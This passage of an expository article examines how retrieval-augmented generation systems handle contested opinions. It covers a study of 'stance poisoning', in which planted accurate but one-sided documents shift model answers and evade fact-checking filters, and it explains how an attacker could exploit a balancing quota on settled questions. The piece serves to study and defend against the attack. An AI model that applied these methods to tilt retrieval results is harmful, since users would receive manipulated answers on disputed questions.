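On a contested question, such as whether a bridge should charge a toll, disagreement with the majority is no sign of poison. A minority position isn't false just because most documents take the other side, and checking may not settle the question. Someone can check a minority claim about a fact, such as whether the bridge does charge a toll or the highway agency's lone correction of an opening date, and removing the claim does little harm if it is false.

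Consensus filters don't make this distinction. If six of ten retrieved passages argue for a toll and four argue against it, Shen and colleagues' filter would presumably drop the four, and the model's answer would not mention any opposition.

A search often returns facts and opinions together. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues at Amazon (2026) give the example of a search for parcel shipping rates, which can return both the official price list and sellers' complaints about the latest increase. A retriever that compares meanings can't tell the two apart. The researchers argue that facts and opinions need opposite treatment. More evidence should bring the system closer to one answer on a factual question, but on a question of opinion it should bring the system closer to an accurate picture of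 how opinions vary, and the reply should preserve that variation.

### Accurate documents that tilt an answer

An attacker can influence an answer about a contested question by adding documents that are factually correct but all argue for the same side. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) call this stance poisoning in *Factual Yet One-Sided*. They tested it on 210 questions about 42 public controversies, such as whether pharmacies should sell birth control without a prescription. The collection already held about 35 arguments per topic, with both sides represented. A language model wrote up to seven more per topic, all for one side, using existing arguments as its sources. Two people checked 252 of the 588 planted documents and, after settling their disagreements, found every checkable claim supported by those sources.

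A second model labelled each answer as for (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1), and the stance score is the average. A score of +0.30 means the share of answers in favour is 30 percentage points higher than the share against. Claude Opus 4.8 scored +0.043 with no planted documents. With seven per topic (18.9% of the debate documents on an average topic), it scored +0.373 when they argued in favour and −0.325 when they argued against. Four other models also shifted in the direction of the planted documents, though one, Gemma, moved only to −0.095 when the documents argued against.

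The planted documents had disproportionate influence because the retriever ranked them highly. When they argued in favour, they took an average of 1.7 of the five places in the model's input, or about 35%.

Checking facts can't catch this attack, since the facts are correct. Filters that look for unusual or repetitive text would probably miss it too. None of the planted documents was a near-copy of another, and the typical document was only slightly more similar to its nearest neighbour than in the human-written set (0.80 compared with 0.77). The planted texts were much more uniform in length, at 45 to 82 words, but an attacker could easily vary that. Yang and colleagues didn't test any of the published poison filters against the attack, so the claim that filters would miss it is an inference from how they work.

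A consensus filter could make the tilt worse, because a few planted documents can turn an even split into a majority, and the filter would then remove the documents on the other side.

Calling such documents poison is also problematic, because a campaign group that uploads seven accurate articles supporting its cause does the same thing as the attacker in this test. The two differ in intention, which isn't in the text, so a filter that blocks the attacker's documents will also block the group's.

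### Balancing the evidence

Yang and colleagues' defence limits how much of the model's input either side can occupy, so it doesn't need to identify the attacker. A small classifier labels the twenty highest-ranked documents as for, against or neutral. A program then picks the two highest-ranked documents in favour, the two highest-ranked against and one neutral document. If a category runs short, the program searches down to rank 50, then fills any remaining gap with the highest-ranked unused documents. The researchers also tell the model that the documents may be unbalanced and that it should weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

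They compared four conditions: no defence, the instruction alone, balancing alone, and both together. The table gives the stance scores for the two largest attacks.

| Planted side and share | No defence | Instruction only | Balancing only | Balancing with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For, 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| For, 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Against, 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
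| Against, 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Balancing accounted for most of the improvement. The instruction alone barely helped when the planted documents argued the "against" side, presumably because it can't supply arguments that the retriever left out. With only two planted documents per topic, the tilt without any defence was small, and the improvement from the full defence was too uncertain to count as clear evidence.

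The defence left many planted documents in place, and the model still read about one per question after balancing. Yang and colleagues also tried maximal marginal relevance, a standard method that picks documents unlike those already chosen. When the planted documents argued against, this method let slightly fewer of them through than balancing did (0.90 compared with 0.99 per question), yet the answers tilted further (−0.148 compared with +0.038). On contested questions, the number of planted documents a defence removes can therefore be a poor guide to how well it protects the answer.

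Balancing did no visible harm when there were no poisoned documents. Another model's average rating of how well the answers covered the relevant arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, while accuracy ratings hardly changed. Labelling twenty documents took 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5% of the time needed to write an answer.

However, a score near zero does not mean that each answer was balanced. The average would also be zero if half of the answers argued strongly for one side and half for the other. The tests were also limited to English text, a single retriever and planted documents written by a language model.

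### Which sides the rule expects to find

The quota assumes that a question has two sides and that the collection contains documents on both, as well as a neutral one. In the tests, the program failed to fill the quota in 10 of 420 cases, each time for lack of a neutral document. On the birth-control question, the classifier labelled none of the top fifty documents neutral, so the model read five genuine documents, three in favour and two against, and answered in favour.

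Balancing can't create a side that is missing. The rule also has no place for a third position. Someone who wants to replace the bridge toll with a charge on all city traffic is neither simply for the toll nor simply against it, but the classifier would have to put that view under one of its three labels. A dissenting view that rejects the terms of the question could be left out this way.

The classifier can also mislabel an argument. For a question about whether people prefer digital voting methods, two planted documents supported electronic voting machines by attacking online voting. The classifier mistook their hostile tone for opposition to the machines, so they filled both places reserved for the opposing side. The model received four documents in favour, all planted, and none against. Without the defence, it would have received three planted documents. At least one of the five chosen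 documents was mislabelled for 30% of questions when the planted documents argued in favour, and for 23% when they argued against. Most errors confused one side with the other.

### Matching the opinions in a collection

Agrawal and colleagues want a system to reproduce the spread of opinion in its collection instead of giving each side equal space. They warn that current RAG systems risk erasing minority voices and producing an artificial consensus where people disagree. Of the 36 RAG test sets they surveyed, only one tests how well a system summarises opinions, and two others test whether it retrieves different perspectives. In one of those two, retrievers found every perspective on a question only 40% of the time, so views can disappear before any poison filter runs.

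Opinion-Aware RAG (O-RAG) changes how documents enter the collection. A language model lists the topics on which the writer of each post expresses an opinion. For each topic, it records whether the opinion is positive or negative, how strong it is, what emotions the writer shows and what kind of evidence the writer gives. It also records facts about the writer, such as how long they have been selling. The system then splits the post into a separate document for each topic, with these labels attached. For example, a post by a seller who likes the forum's moderators but hates the fees becomes two searchable documents.

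Agrawal and colleagues scored each opinion from −30 (strongly negative) to +30 (strongly positive) and compared the retrieved opinions with those in the whole collection. They used the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 60% of the opinions in a collection score −30 and 40% score +30, but the retrieved set splits 80% to 20%. Matching the collection requires moving 20% of the retrieved opinions by 60 points, so the distance is 0.2 × 60 = 12.

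O-RAG reduced this distance by 18% on a forum for online sellers and by 24%, 40% and 48% on reviews of three hotels. Amazon colleagues then compared 48 pairs of replies about the seller forum without knowing which system had written which. They had to choose the reply that better reflected a diverse range of opinions, and they chose O-RAG's in 79.2% of cases. This figure doesn't measure accuracy or usefulness.

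The results are less clear for under-represented writers. O-RAG's retrieved documents covered 68% of the sellers' revenue bands, compared with 78% for ordinary RAG, and also fewer levels of selling experience. Agrawal and colleagues found that ordinary RAG's wider coverage came from off-topic documents. Among documents that mentioned the topic, O-RAG covered more kinds of seller. But the researchers had chosen topics on which opinions were already divided, which may overstate the benefit. Splitting the posts accounted for much of the gain. With one of the two language models tested for this, splitting alone produced a wider range of opinions than the full system.

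Complaints about fees and hotel rooms are a mild form of dissent, and the study included no political or scientific disputes. It also involved no planted documents or poison filter. It supports the claim that ordinary retrieval can misrepresent the opinions in a collection, but offers no direct evidence about how filters affect dissenters.

### Equal space or proportional space

Giving each side equal space can make a fringe view look more respectable than it is, which journalists call false balance. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines it as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favours one of them. It traces the problem to applying a rule for opinions to matters of fact, where the truth needn't lie between the two sides.

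Suppose 100 documents discuss a question and only two take the minority side. If both rank in the top fifty, the 2 + 2 + 1 quota gives them two of the five places, so a view found in 2% of the documents makes up 40% of the documents the model reads.

An attacker could exploit this. On a question that experts consider settled, such as whether smoking causes cancer, the opposing side may have almost no documents, and two planted ones anywhere in the top fifty would fill it. Yang and colleagues designed their method for questions without a widely accepted answer and tested it only on those. An operator who used it more widely would first need a way to recognise settled questions.

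*Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) describes a more extreme version of the danger. The researchers gave a customised GPT a retrieval collection of fringe scientific material, without retraining the model, and asked experts to mark its answers. They warn that such a system can give misleading answers that look knowledgeable.

Giving views space in proportion to their prevalence avoids overstating fringe views, but it can leave out a small minority entirely. If the system drew five of the 100 documents at random, it would include at least one of the two minority documents only about 10% of the time. With twenty documents, the chance would be about 36%. Agrawal and colleagues accept that a minority view should stay small, and they respond to the worry about harmful views by calling for representation "proportional to prevalence". They add that users can't check what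 is missing when a filter removes views without their seeing it.

As Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge, a view's prevalence in a collection isn't the same as its prevalence among people, and an attacker can change its prevalence in the collection. If a topic in the stance-poisoning test has 18 documents for and 17 against, adding seven in favour makes it 25 to 17, and a system that matched the collection perfectly would present a 60–40 split. The planted documents would then get 17% of the places, which is still a smaller distortion than the retriever caused by itself when it gave them about 35%.

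Wikipedia's editors have faced the same choice. Larry Sanger, a co-founder who now criticises the site's neutrality, contrasts its current policy with his 2002 draft, which told editors to "fairly represent all sides of a dispute". The current policy asks for proportionate coverage of the significant views that reliable sources have published. Coverage therefore depends on both how significant a view is and who has published it, and a new or unpopular group may fail both tests.

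Neither rule works well for claims of fact, because a minority claim should get more than its share if it is correct and less if it is false. Searching for decisive evidence works better for such claims than any quota.

### Whose writing earlier filters removed

Filters can also remove dissent because of how people write. The best evidence comes from filters that developers use to clean web text before training a language model. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, studied C4, a collection of 365 million web pages used to train models such as T5. C4's makers had removed every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions.

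The list removed about 8% of the pages that had passed the other filters, but 42% of those in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues assigned the dialects with a statistical model trained on tweets, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is very large. When they grouped a sample of 100,000 removed pages by subject, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

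Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined a filter that works more like an outlier test. They rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter, which scores a page by how much it resembles Wikipedia, books and popular web articles, and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high-school newspapers. Articles from schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each factor had a modest effect. For example, when local home values were twice as high, the average score was one percentage point higher. Together, the factors explained only about 14% of the variation between schools.

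The same filter did not distinguish between news sites that fact-checkers rate as reliable and those they rate as unreliable. It favored a formal style and certain subjects, and an unreliable site can easily supply both.

The two studies show that a filter can unintentionally remove some people's writing far more often than other people's, and that resemblance to standard prose is a poor test of truth, but neither tested a poison filter for RAG. Whether poison filters have the same effect depends partly on how much they remove. The perplexity filter in Kumar and Sahaym's comparison removed hardly any legitimate passages, so it could do little harm of this kind. But they tested it on formal texts, and it might remove more legitimate passages from a collection of forum posts.

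It is also hard to predict which writers a perplexity filter would affect. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026), a study of programs that detect AI-written text, notes that non-native writers of English often produce text with lower perplexity than native writers do. The researchers found the reverse for Czech, using a closely related measure. A filter that removes only high-perplexity text might therefore spare non-native writers of English and penalise non-native writers of Czech.

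*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tests seven training filters on web pages and also finds effects in both directions. One word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men, while a quality filter removed 33% of mentions of Western women and 45% of those of Western men.

For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences from the web. The students would have kept 88.5% of the content that training filters had flagged. That figure probably overstates the usual error rate, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

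The reason given for keeping 54 sentences was that they expressed a political viewpoint. One accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners for its voter drive. The training filters passed it, but all three guardrails tested (models that screen what a deployed system reads and writes) flagged it as unsafe. The sentence also makes a checkable factual accusation, so a system that kept it for its viewpoint would still have to decide how to present the accusation.
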